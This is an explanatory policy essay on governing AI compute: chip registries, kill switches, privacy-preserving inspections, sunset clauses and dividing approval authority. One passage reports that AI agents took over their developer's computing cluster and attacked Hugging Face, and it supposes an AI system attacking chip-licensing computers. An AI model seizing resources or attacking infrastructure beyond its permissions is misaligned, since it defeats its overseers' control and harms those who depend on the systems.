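The Chip Security Act would not create a pause button. The June version does not direct officials to require physical hardware changes for location checks, a kill switch, or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. But it does not ban these measures either, so officials might be able to require them under other legal powers.

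### The case against building the means

Companies, political groups and researchers rent space in large data centres, so reports on the use of those centres could reveal their private information, even if regulators are interested only in AI training. Sastry and colleagues take this danger seriously, and cite concerns from Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard about civil liberties and central control of computing.

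The records would also attract spies, because they could include training details that AI companies share with only a few employees and data centre locations that cloud companies rarely publish. If the stolen details help others build a dangerous model, the oversight system will have helped spread the capability it was meant to contain.

A disabling mechanism creates a different danger, because criminals or a hostile state could use it to shut down computers that hospitals, banks or armies depend on. An AI system might do the same. In July, according to the Institute for Progress, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own computing clusters before they attacked Hugging Face. A system that can do this might also attack the computers that issue chip licences.

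Large companies may try to shape the rules, and might support requirements that small competitors cannot meet. Many of the people asking for tools to pace AI development are employed by the companies that those tools would regulate. Their concern may be sincere, but if the companies design the mechanisms, as Schulman would prefer, critics will reasonably ask whether the design protects the companies.

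Even a system built in good faith gives great power to whoever controls it. Many companies and governments now hold computing power. A single authority that decides who may use large amounts of it could favour its allies, suppress its opponents or make bad economic decisions. A later government could inherit the system and use it for purposes its designers never intended.

The most serious version of this objection, which some critics have made on AI forums, is that draconian measures can raise the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. To stop every dangerous training run in the world, an authority might need the power to inspect any country and punish those that refuse. If a tyrant gained control of that authority, there might be no independent country left to resist, and people might lose their freedom permanently.

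On the table's figures, at a 30% chance of danger, building early stops being the best choice once its total cost exceeds 14. If the means of control cost 5 apart from misuse, the total passes 14 when there is more than a 9% chance that someone misuses them to cause a loss of 100, as large as the loss from uncontrolled AI. Nobody can estimate that chance well, but it is surely lower for a list of chips than for a worldwide switch.

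Supporters reply that governments without better tools will resort to worse ones when people become frightened. The Institute for Progress points out that fourteen American states are already considering bans on new data centres and that New York has paused permits for very large ones. These measures respond mainly to local opposition, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do after an AI disaster, but they do show that politicians will use crude measures under pressure. However, a shutdown mechanism is easier to use if it already exists, so building one in advance could also make a hasty shutdown more likely.

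### Limiting the rules to industrial-scale computing

Most of the proposed safeguards protect against only some of these dangers. Excluding small computers from controls protects ordinary people the most. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres were only about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022. They calculated in 2024 that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far more than ordinary users could pay. The June version of the Chip Security Act likewise covers only data-centre chips, and only outside the United States.

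This safeguard does not protect the trade secrets of the companies the rules still cover, or prevent abuse of power over them. It may also become harder to maintain, because more efficient training gives officials a reason to include smaller machines. If people learn to train capable models on large numbers of linked gaming chips, regulators can no longer separate consumer hardware from the rest.

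### Checks that reveal very little

Inspectors do not always need to see an owner's data to check whether the owner is keeping an agreement. Meters on a data centre's power supply could show what type of work the chips are doing. Inspectors could also have a few jobs rerun, without seeing the data, to confirm that the results match the owner's declaration. A trusted AI system might examine secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Nuclear inspectors have developed comparable "information barriers" that confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design.

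If such checks work, they greatly reduce the risks of surveillance and leaks. But they are not yet mature. They also work only at sites that inspectors know about, so intelligence agencies would still have to search for hidden data centres. To find weaknesses early, the Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without detection or for proving that another team had cheated.

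Private checks, which tell a regulator only whether a company complied, don't limit what the government does with that information. A regulator can still punish a political opponent by changing the rules. Shared control over large runs also conflicts with secrecy, because the people who must approve a run need to know enough about it to judge its danger.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. A review can remove rules that have become useless or that cover harmless computing, but it can also extend the rules. The yearly assessments in the June version of the Chip Security Act are meant to find ways to strengthen the checks, although a separate clause lets officials waive requirements that overburden American companies. Reviews protect liberty better if someone outside the agency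 conducts them and also considers which powers the agency no longer needs.

If a law has an expiry date, the government has to justify continuing it, and the power lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. This makes it harder for a temporary measure to become permanent. But when a training cap expires, developers could suddenly use much more compute, as critics of pauses fear. A law could avoid this by letting the power to impose new limits expire while existing limits rise on a fixed schedule.

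Expiry dates suit some means of control better than others. If a chip registry closes for two years, officials lose track of the chips sold in that time, and the record is hard to repair. If the law behind a licensing system expires and nobody renews the licences, chips that need a licence to run will stop working. If engineers instead design the chips to run freely without a licence, all the limits end when the licences lapse. Designers have to choose between these options before they make the chips, possibly years before anyone knows how the law will end.

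### Dividing the authority

Requiring several independent bodies to agree makes it harder for one government, company or thief to misuse the system. It also makes deadlock more likely. Suppose three bodies judge whether a large run may start, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others. If all three have to approve, they let only 0.1% of dangerous runs start, but they block 27% of safe ones. If approval from any two is enough, both error rates are 2.8%.

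The mistakes may not be independent in practice. Three agencies could face the same political pressure, and a flaw in shared software could let an attacker forge all the signatures. Public consultation, whistleblower protections and an inspector general inside the regulator can expose abuses and make capture by large companies harder, though usually only after the harm has begun.

These safeguards reduce the danger of a disabling mechanism but cannot remove it, because a government that controls all the bodies also controls the mechanism. Someone who fears this more than uncontrolled AI can still support a registry of large data-centre chips and research on private checks, which take time to develop and don't let anyone turn off a computer.
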